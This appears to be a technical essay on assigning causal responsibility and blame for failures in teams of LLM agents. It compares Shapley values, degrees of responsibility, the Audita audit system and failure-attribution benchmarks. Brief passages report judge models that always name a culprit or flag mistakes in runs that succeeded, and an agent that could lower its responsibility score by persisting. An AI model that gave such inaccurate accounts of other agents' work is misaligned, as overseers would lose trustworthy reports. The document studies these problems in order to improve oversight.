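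The three faults can return in six orders. In the two where A returns first, the run fails when the next fault returns, which is B in one order and C in the other. In the other four, at least one wrong approval, B or C, is already in place, so the run fails when A returns. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The general formula also covers runs in which chance plays a part. Let n be the number of faults, and let v(S) be the probability of failure when only the faults in the set S are in place. Then the Shapley value of fault i is

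φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The second bracket is the difference made by adding fault i to S. The first bracket weights that difference by the share of orders in which the faults in S, and no others, come before i.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fix | Would correcting this fault alone have saved the run? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
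| Degree of responsibility | How close was the failure to depending on this fault? | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | How much of the failure goes to this fault if the parts must add up to the whole? | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Shapley values must add up to the total change in the probability of failure because, whatever order the faults are added in, the probability moves from its value with no faults to its value with all of them, and each change along the way is assigned to one fault. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 election, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6. If the shop charged each agent's vendor its degree times the loss, it would collect €720 for a loss of €360. With Shapley values, it would charge €240 for the proposer and €60 for each approver.

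The single-fix scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the shop required both approvals, correcting any one fault would save the run, so each fault would have a single-fix score of 1, a degree of responsibility of 1, and a Shapley value of 1/3.

Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial three-step run that could fail only if two particular steps both went wrong. His software holds some steps at what the agent actually did and has the agent decide the others again, rather than correcting them, so v(S) is the failure rate with the steps in S held. The values should have added up to 0.91, not 1, because the run would still fail 9% of the time if the agent decided everything again. A 9% failure rate implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time. The two are interchangeable, so each should get half of 0.91, or 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them and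 close to nothing for the third step, for a total of 0.909.

Testing one step at a time would count much of this failure twice. When the agent decides the earlier of the two steps again, it also decides the later one again, and the failure rate falls by 0.91. When it decides only the later step again, the rate falls by 0.70. These reductions add up to 1.61, far more than the total to be divided between the steps. Shah reports the same kind of overcounting in his experiment.

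### Two formulas that disagree

Chockler and Halpern based their formula on the 2001 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that a cause in that version is always a single event. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a cause can consist of several events, such as the two approvals together. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives a newer formula that allows for this, and Du and Chen also use it. The formula gives a single event a degree of responsibility of 1/(x + w), where x is the number of events in the cause, w is the number of variables held fixed in the witness, and x + w is as small as possible.

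Du and Chen present this as a way to recover the older formula, and it does so for the patient sender, which waits for both verdicts. The two approvals together are a cause and nothing needs to stay fixed, so each approval has responsibility 1/2. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together are a cause, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

The formulas disagree when one fault prevents another from taking effect. For example, the impatient sender pays on the first approval and never reads the second. The first approval is a cause if we hold fixed that the sender did not use the second. Holding that fixed changes no values, so k = 0 and the older formula gives 1. The newer formula counts the variable held fixed, so it gives 1/2.

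| Step | Single fix | 1/(k + 1) | 1/(x + w) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the wrong order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B: the approval the sender used | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C: the approval the sender never read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Chockler and Halpern give two different degrees of responsibility for Suzy, whose rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives. In their introduction, they put her degree at 1/2 because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. In their worked example, they calculate a degree of 1 if the model records whose rock hit. They then point out that the value of 1 relies on a situation in which Billy throws and misses, even though his aim is perfect. If we exclude that situation, her degree is 1/2 again.

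Both answers seem reasonable, but to different questions. If an insurer asks which approval released the money, 1 for the first and 0 for the second is a better description. If an engineer asks how easily the shop could have avoided the failure, 1/2 is useful because it reflects that a second faulty approver was ready to take over. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore say which formula they used.

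The Shapley value does worse than either formula here. It gives 1/6 to an approval that nobody read, because it uses only the outcomes of correcting different sets of faults, and those outcomes are the same for both senders.

### Objections to the numbers

Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams in which several agents act over time, each sees only part of the situation, and their joint actions set the probabilities of what happens next. They object that an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by being more persistent. In their example, an assassin poisons a victim's water. If he had no plan to try again, his degree is 1. If he would have poisoned the water at his next chance, then to show that the first poisoning made a difference, we must also hold fixed that he did not act at that next chance, so his degree drops to 1/2. Similarly, an AI agent could halve its degree of responsibility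 for a harmful payment if it would have tried again had the first attempt been blocked.

They avoid this by not counting the agent's own actions among the variables held fixed, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. The 1/(k + 1) formula also gives both a degree of 1, since the assassin did not act a second time and nothing has to change. So the objection applies to the newer formula and is a reason to prefer the older one when an agent is its own backup.

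An example by Livengood, which Halpern discusses, shows a different weakness in the older formula. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2, and a third candidate, C, gets no votes. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by also voting for C. The older definitions therefore count B's two supporters as causes of A's victory. Their degree of responsibility is 1/9, barely less than the 1/8 for A's own supporters. The 2015 definition avoids this because a witness may not change anyone's vote.

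Triantafyllou and colleagues also object that the degree depends on a single cause, however many others the agent took part in. They propose a weighted average over all the causes and their witnesses, and try it on a team version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In one game, two agents with five cards each drew 0–0 with their opponents, and the result had 19 cause–witness pairs. As the weights reflected more detail about these pairs, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. This is awkward for their proposal, because nothing in the game shows which weights are right.

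They also think some of the identified causes are mistaken. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If we hold fixed that the assassin chose the wine, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of the death under Halpern's 2015 definition, with degree 1/2. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin would always have picked the other drink. Their own definition gives the bodyguard a degree of 0. Correcting problems of this kind changed the simple degree in only one of 250 simulated games, though it could greatly change the weighted averages.

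Shapley values depend heavily on how the run is divided into steps. Suppose the log splits the proposer's work into two steps, choosing the amount and writing the order, and that correcting either one would have prevented the failure. Each of these steps now gets 5/12 and each approval gets 1/12. The proposer's share has risen from 2/3 to 5/6, although it did the same work and its degree of responsibility is still 1.

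If we leave the proposer's work as one step and add the sender's payment, the same arithmetic gives the sender 5/12, as much as the proposer, although the sender made no mistake. We could divide the failure only among mistakes, as in the first table, but then somebody has to decide which steps were mistakes before calculating anything.

Both measures can also lower an agent's responsibility because its colleagues were careless. If ten approvers all pass the wrong order and one approval is enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/110, while the proposer's Shapley value rises to 10/11. It would be strange to tell the tenth approver that its check mattered less because nine others had also failed to look. The best reply is probably that these numbers measure contributions to an outcome, not how badly each approver did its job.

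Shapley values can be hard to compute, as can degrees of responsibility in general. Shapley values for 66 steps involve 2⁶⁶ possible sets, so Shah's software samples random orders instead. For degrees of responsibility, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, prove that a computer can find them for many team plans in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their method starts from a plan written as structural equations, which isn't available for a team of language models whose steps are determined during the run.

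### What an agent could have known

A degree of responsibility takes no account of what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected its action to have. List the situations the agent considered possible before it acted, and then calculate

degree of blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

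They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the refund example, suppose the first approver thinks that one order in ten is wrong and that the second approver catches 80% of wrong orders. Approving a right order does no harm. For a wrong order, the first approver's degree of responsibility is 1 if the second approver would refuse it and 1/2 if the second approver would also pass it. The first approver's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.09.

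That seems far too lenient, because the approver had the purchase record and could have seen that the order was wrong. If the probability that the order is wrong is set to 1, the degree of blame is 0.9. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if he had no idea of the danger, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either what a person believed or what he should have believed, so somebody still has to choose which to use.

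For AI agents, it is probably also more practical to use what the agent should have believed than what it did believe. A log can show that an approver received the purchase record, but it doesn't contain the probabilities the approver assigned to different situations, if it assigned any.

An agent can deserve blame without being a cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under his 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. But if the second company had thought the first equally likely to dump 50 kg or 100 kg, its degree of blame would be 1/2, because its 60 kg would make the difference only if the first dumped 50 kg.

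The reverse also happens, and the sender in the refund run is an example. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask how much the agent could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, by its own beliefs, and at what cost. For an action a and an alternative a′, they multiply two numbers:

- the amount by which a′ would have made the outcome less likely, or 0 if it would not have;
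- (N − extra cost of a′) / N, where a larger N gives less weight to cost, and the extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a.

The degree of blameworthiness is the highest product among the alternatives. The second number explains why we don't usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save another person.

Suppose the sender believes that 1% of approved orders have the wrong amount. Paying €40 on an order for €400 would then look almost certain to be a mistake, so this alternative contributes 0. Holding the payment would lower the chance of sending the wrong amount from 1% to 0 but leave a customer waiting, 99 times out of 100 for no reason. If the delay halves the product, the sender's blameworthiness is 0.005. The sender's degree of responsibility is 1, given that it could have departed from the order, so a step on which the whole failure depended can be almost blameless.

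Under this approach, however, neither approver is blameworthy if each is certain that the other will approve the order, because neither can lower the probability of the wrong payment by refusing. Braham and van Hees avoid this problem with a different condition, which Beckers restates using causal models. On their account, an agent is responsible if its action passed the NESS test and it believed that some alternative was less likely to *cause* the outcome. An approver that refuses an order can't cause its payment, so both approvers are responsible.

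But an agent that tries only to avoid being a cause may make things worse. Suppose an agent can handle an order itself, with a 10% risk of error, or pass it to a colleague who gets half of such orders wrong. Braham and van Hees's account covers only direct causes, so an agent that passed the order on would not count as a cause of an error, even though it had made one five times as likely. Beckers therefore asks the agent first to minimise the probability of the outcome, and then, where possible, the probability of causing it. He also replaces the plain NESS test with his Counterfactual NESS definition, which covers indirect causes.

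Beckers intends his definition to apply to AI systems, so it requires little agency. He counts an action as under a system's control if it results from the system's program running correctly. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and on the downsides of the alternatives. Taken literally, his condition could make the sender responsible because holding every payment would minimise the chance of sending the wrong amount, but that would be a poor reason to blame it.

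Anyone who asks a language model to assign blame adopts whatever standard the model uses. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave ten language models descriptions of two people trying to lift a box together, with each person's strength and effort. People who judge such cases consider how hard each person tried and how much harder they could have tried. Most of the models' answers instead followed the force each person applied, which is strength multiplied by effort. The difference appeared mainly when the lift failed. A weak person doing their best and a strong person hardly trying can apply the same force, so judging by force may miss what most people would blame someone for. Larger models were closer to human judgments, but none of the models tested was newer than 2024.

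### A verdict in four parts

Du and Chen's audit system, Audita, reports causation and fault separately. It requires every agent to sign its messages, cite the messages it acted on and state the effect it intended. After a failure, the system works in three stages:

1. It checks whether each message's intended effect happened and fed into the failure. If not, the message gets a degree of 0.
2. It grades the remaining messages with the 1/(x + w) formula and gives each agent the highest grade among its messages.
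3. It replays the run with each proposed cause changed and the witness held fixed. It reports the cause only if the risk of failure falls by a set margin.

The verdict follows the elements of negligence law, namely duty, breach, causation and harm. For the original refund run, where the harm is an overpayment of €360, it would look like this:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
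| Proposer | Write the amount owed | Yes | 1 |
| First approver | Check the order against the purchase record | Yes | 1/2 |
| Second approver | Check the order against the purchase record | Yes | 1/2 |
| Sender | Pay the amount on an approved order | No | 1 |

Audita holds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and helped cause the outcome, so it would clear the sender. In the case of the impatient sender, it would report that the second approver breached its duty but that the breach did not affect the outcome.

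Requiring a breach also protects innocent agents from blame. Du and Chen prove that other participants can make an agent a genuine cause of harm even when it follows all its rules. They did this in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 in every one. The agent had breached no duty, so Audita never found it culpable, but a method that infers guilt from causation alone would have.

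In one set of experiments, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school arithmetic problems. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure by doing its duty properly. Any method that names only one culprit gets such cases partly wrong. The other set, CulpaBench, consists of simulated robot accidents whose structures come from 42 public accident records. The table shows how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones, where 0 is perfect.

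| Method | Arithmetic team | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the arithmetic problems, a version of Audita without access to the right answers did about as well, with an error of 0.159. However, the "true" degrees come from the same kind of formula and the same duties that Audita uses. The perfect score on CulpaBench therefore shows that the software correctly applies Du and Chen's definition, but not that the definition is right. The Shapley value measures a different quantity, so some error was inevitable. Even so, its error was lower than Audita's (0.041 against 0.111) when the arithmetic team used the smallest of three language models.

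The results for accidents with no culprit don't depend on how one grades responsibility. In 300 of these accidents, Audita assigned no blame. Qwen2.5-72B, the language model that read the logs, named a culprit every time, even though its instructions allowed the answer "none". It is an older model, and newer ones may do better.

Audita's guarantees assume that the system can re-execute the run exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. With hosted language models, repeated replays and statistics replace exact replay. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination out of the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not blame anyone wrongly. Its exact search takes about a second for eight candidates, and the computation doubles with each additional one, so searching a long run could be infeasible.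 On the recorded logs of Who&When, which nobody can re-execute, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language models that simply read the logs.

The verdicts also depend heavily on what counts as a duty. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. They prove that no standard based on the record alone can settle every case if agents that follow their duties sometimes make honest mistakes. A standard that clears all such agents will also clear some whose wrong answers caused harm.

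## How far labelled errors match the steps that mattered

In the made-up refund run, we know the faults, the causes and the fixable steps, and they differ. In real runs, the usual evidence is a label made by a person or a language model that reads the record and marks the step where things went wrong. Several studies from 2026 help show how well these labels match the steps that affected the outcome.

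Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, made the most direct comparison. They had an agent, running on the model Qwen3.6-27B, attempt 150 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. They then studied 47 failed runs on bugs that the agent had fixed in two to six of its eight attempts. For these runs they estimated the *prefix value*, the probability that the agent succeeds if it carries on from a given step with the steps it has left (the limit was 100). The procedure was:

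1. Rebuild the state at a step by re-executing the recorded commands, and check the outputs and changed files against the record each time. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, and the researchers replaced them where they could.
2. Let the agent continue eight times from each of a series of points, mostly five or ten steps apart, and count the successes.
3. Where the success rate falls by at least 25 points between two neighbouring points, test the steps in between to find where it falls.
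4. For steps that a judge has labelled, run at least 16 continuations from just before the step and 16 from just after it.

This took 331 continuations per failed run on average. The *drop* at a step is the prefix value before it minus the prefix value after it, the same subtraction used earlier to divide the lost chances between the wrong plan and the missed check. In one run, a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

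Four OpenAI models then read the runs and marked the first mistake in each, or answered that there was none. Two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs. No other pair agreed on more than 21. Ten of the runs had succeeded, though the judges didn't know this, and Sol and Astra each marked a mistake in eight of those ten. With a weaker agent, they each marked one in all ten successful runs. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later repaired, but they can't have caused a failure, because the runs succeeded.

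The judges placed 162 labels on the 47 failed runs. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 107 (66%) of the labelled steps. The table shows where the labels fell relative to the largest drop and to the *point of no return*, after which the chance of success almost certainly stayed below 15%.

| Position of the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
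| After the largest drop, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

Shen and colleagues call the drop the cause of the failure and anything after it a symptom. They count 132 of the 162 labels (81%) as symptoms, but only 88 of these came after the largest drop. The other 44 came before it or in runs without one, at steps with no drop, so it's odd to call them symptoms of it. The labels also rarely fell near the first visible sign of trouble. In runs with an explicit signal, such as a failing test, only 3 of 138 labels were within a step of it. Elsewhere they conclude that the labels are neither causes nor consistently symptoms, which fits the numbers better.

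The count of 7 labels at the largest drop also understates how good the labels are. In simulations based on the measured curves, the procedure itself found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the loss, so there was often no single step for a judge to find. The labels still carried some information, since the steps within one of a GPT-6 label accounted for 16% of the total loss on average, compared with 4% for a random step.

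The judges seem to have looked for mistakes where they become visible. Edits to the code made up 31% of their labels but only 6% of the steps with the largest drop. Most of the largest drops came at steps where the agent was only reading, and in 35 of 47 runs the largest drop came no later than the first edit. A human software engineer who labelled some of the runs flagged only one of the ten successes. But there was no drop at five of the ten labels that the researchers could test.

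### What a missing drop can show

A drop of zero means the agent's chances of success were as good after the step as just before it, so letting the agent decide again at that point would not have helped on average. A step that was a mistake or a cause of the failure can still have a drop of zero, for several reasons.

Suppose a wrong €400 order comes from outside the team, one approval is enough to release it, and each approver independently passes a wrong order half the time. The sender waits for both verdicts. At the start, the chance that both approvers refuse is 25%. When the first approver wrongly approves, the chance falls to 0, and it stays there when the second makes the same mistake. Each approval was enough to release the money, but the whole drop occurs at the first. If the second approver had checked first, the drop would have occurred at that approver's step instead.

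If both approvers always pass wrong orders, the chance of success is 0 from the start and never drops. Shen and colleagues' sample excludes such cases because they kept only tasks that the agent sometimes solved, which ruled out the 28 of 150 tasks that it failed all eight times.

The chance of success at the labelled step helps to interpret the label. If the agent still succeeds in 40% of continuations after a labelled mistake, the mistake was not enough to make the run fail. The agent may often repair it, or it may nearly always make that mistake, so that letting it decide again changes nothing. If the chance was already close to zero, as it was for the 43 labels after the point of no return, the labelled error could be a second fault sufficient to cause failure or merely a consequence of an earlier one. Distinguishing these would require correcting the earlier error, forcing the labelled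 step to repeat what it did, and checking whether the run still fails.

Noise could also hide some real drops. With 16 continuations on each side, a true fall from 45% to 35% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. But if none of the labelled steps had any effect, chance alone would still produce an apparent drop at somewhat under half of them, and the researchers measured a drop at only a third. The results are therefore good evidence that most labels didn't mark a point where this agent became much less likely to succeed. They are much weaker evidence that the labelled steps were not mistakes, or that they played no part in the failure.

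The decision to abandon a run and start again should depend on the agent's chances of success. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when measurements showed a fresh start was more likely to succeed would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had labelled as an error would lower it by 3 to 8 points. This comparison somewhat favours the measurements, since it assumes that restarting based on them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. But when they actually restarted the agent in 30 of the runs, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on.

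### Why annotators disagree

If labels recorded an objective fact about a run, careful experts should mostly agree on them. The three experts who labelled MP-Bench, the benchmark in the study by In and colleagues, often disagreed, though each had at least five years of experience in AI. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

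Multiple causes alone would not explain why the experts disagreed, because each expert could mark as many steps as they liked. If a run had three causes and all three experts recognised them, they would all have marked the same three steps. For multiple causes to lead to disagreement, the experts must also have overlooked some of them or disagreed about what counts as a cause.

The instructions make the second explanation plausible. The experts had to say whether each action was "correct" or "incorrect" and what the agent should have done instead, but not whether a different action would have changed the outcome. So although the benchmark describes the marked steps as failure-inducing, the experts were judging fault. The researchers wanted to see different perspectives, so they gave the experts no shared standard for judging it.

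Some of the disagreement is probably poor labelling. The experts spent about 31 minutes on each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, so they had less than a minute per step. Models can also be inconsistent. In Shen and colleagues' study, OpenAI o3 gave the same answer three times in a row for only 5 of 20 runs. Repeated answers from one model still differed less than answers from different models in a study by In and colleagues, so for models at least, the disagreement is more than random variation. Having each expert mark some runs twice would show whether that is also true of people.

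People can agree about failures when the question is coarser. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a programming benchmark into fixed categories that separate an agent's own failures from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement in MP-Bench comes from the question rather than careless experts, though nobody has measured how much.

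From this disagreement, In and colleagues derive a ranking in which the steps that all three experts marked should be fixed first. That is a sensible way to collect opinions about fault, but it doesn't rank steps by their effect. In the original refund run, all three experts would presumably mark the proposer and both approvers, so the three would rank equally, although correcting the proposer alone would have saved the run.

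### When the last step is usually right

Labels can also follow a convention so closely that the labelled step can be found without reading the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* built a test from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent gave up without making the change the customer needed, often handing the customer to a human. An agent that never changes a booking could have changed it at any of several steps, so no single step stands out as the one where it failed. The benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the transcript.

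In three sets of these runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In the set where it was right 88% of the time, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step. These figures don't carry over to other benchmarks. On Who&When, the best such rule finds 16% of the labelled steps in runs by algorithmically assembled teams and 12% in runs by the hand-built team.

GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule on all three sets because it tended to choose an early root cause. Mistral-Small-24B matched the labels 41% of the time on one set and 5% on another. After the researchers told it that omissions are labelled at the point of giving up, it scored 85% and 31%. On the first set, most of its errors therefore came from using a different rule for which step to name, not from misunderstanding the runs.

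The paper also checked how many τ-bench failures have a step after which even the right actions could no longer produce the right final records. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one, and on those failures the last-step rule did little better than chance. Shen and colleagues found a point of no return in all 47 of their runs. The two results are compatible because Shen and colleagues asked whether the same fallible agent was likely to rescue the run, while the τ-bench check was whether a perfect agent could. The step at which a run is lost therefore depends on which agent continues from there, just as the choice of edit depended on which executor replayed the run.

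The paper recommends reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. That would remove credit for exploiting a labelling convention, but the labels could still be a poor guide to causes. In TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, 81.1% of the 143 runs have more than one marked error, and the average is about four. Choosing a single label for one of those runs would mean picking among several candidates.

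### Planting the error

*Who&When Pro* injects errors into successful runs, which avoids relying on anyone's judgment. According to *ReCast*, it keeps a new run only if the error turned success into failure. The benchmark covers three kinds of input and tasks from 26 existing benchmarks.

Unless chance intervened, each injected error is by construction a but-for cause of its failure, because the run succeeded with the original action and failed with the error in its place. A harmless change could still pass the filter if the agent then failed by chance. This is a real possibility, because about half of the unedited reruns of successful web tasks failed in the study by Luan and colleagues.

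The same construction leaves out most overdetermined failures. A shop might receive a wrong order from outside, which both approvers correctly refuse. If one approval is enough, injecting a wrong approval releases the €400, and the run enters the benchmark with one wrong approval. Both approvers would be wrong only if the second made its own mistake after the injection, and the label would still mark only the first mistake. If the shop requires both approvals, a single injected approval changes nothing, and the filter discards the run, so failures that need two mistakes are also rare in the benchmark. The filter also removes errors that agents repair, which may be common, since most planted errors in the experiments by Pothuru and colleagues did no lasting harm.

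The benchmark contains the cases where the fixable step was also a cause of the failure. It can measure how well a model finds a single error that mattered, but a high score would be of little help in judging the approvers in the original refund run.

Models find these planted errors fairly well. On the benchmark's text runs, *ReCast* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna found 33.3% of them when it read the whole record at once and 63.6% when it went step by step. Random guessing found 25.7%, so many of the runs must be short. The *ReCast* system, which trains a small network on another model's internal signals, reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. With different training data, it found only 45.4% and 33.3% of the labelled steps in the two parts of Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, especially after training on thousands of others made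 in the same way. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) avoids artificial errors by collecting 1,140 failures that agents produced on their own in long tasks, but somebody again has to judge which step was the root cause.

### Scores in late 2026

Who&When is still the most common test, so it offers the best comparison over time. The table shows how often each method identified the exact labelled step.

| Method | Algorithmically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
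|---|---|---|
| Best rule based on position alone | 16% | 12% |
| Results reported with the benchmark in 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Scoring steps by a model's internal signals, without step labels | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Small network trained on labelled failures | 45.4% | 33.3% |

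The results for directly prompted models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which didn't test the GPT-6 models that Shen and colleagues used as judges. GPT-5.6 Terra's best score was 33 of 63 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 11 of 28. With so few runs, a difference of a few percentage points between methods means little.

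The tracing method from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* follows information backwards from the final failure, then has the model judge which correction would have prevented that failure, without replaying anything. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that later steps often look worse than the error that led to them. In one of its examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends many steps trying to recover. The paper's method gives an earlier step a higher score if suspicious later steps drew heavily on it.

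Scores have risen a great deal since 2025, and quite different methods now match about half of the labels on the easier part of the benchmark and a third or slightly more on the harder part. The scores may be approaching a limit set by the labels, which are informed guesses by people who couldn't replay the runs. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, named the labelled step in 12.7% of the easier runs when it examined them step by step, but a simple classifier reading its internal signals identified that step in 47.6%. They conclude that the model has the answer internally but fails to output it. However, they trained the classifier on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step the annotators tend to mark.

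A method that agrees more with labelled errors is not necessarily better at finding where a run was lost. Shen and colleagues ranked their judges and some simple rules by agreement with other models' labels and by the share of the agent's lost chances that fell near the chosen step. The two rankings were only moderately related. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, came first on agreement but fourth on the share of lost chances. The two larger GPT-6 models came third and fourth on agreement but first and second on lost chances.
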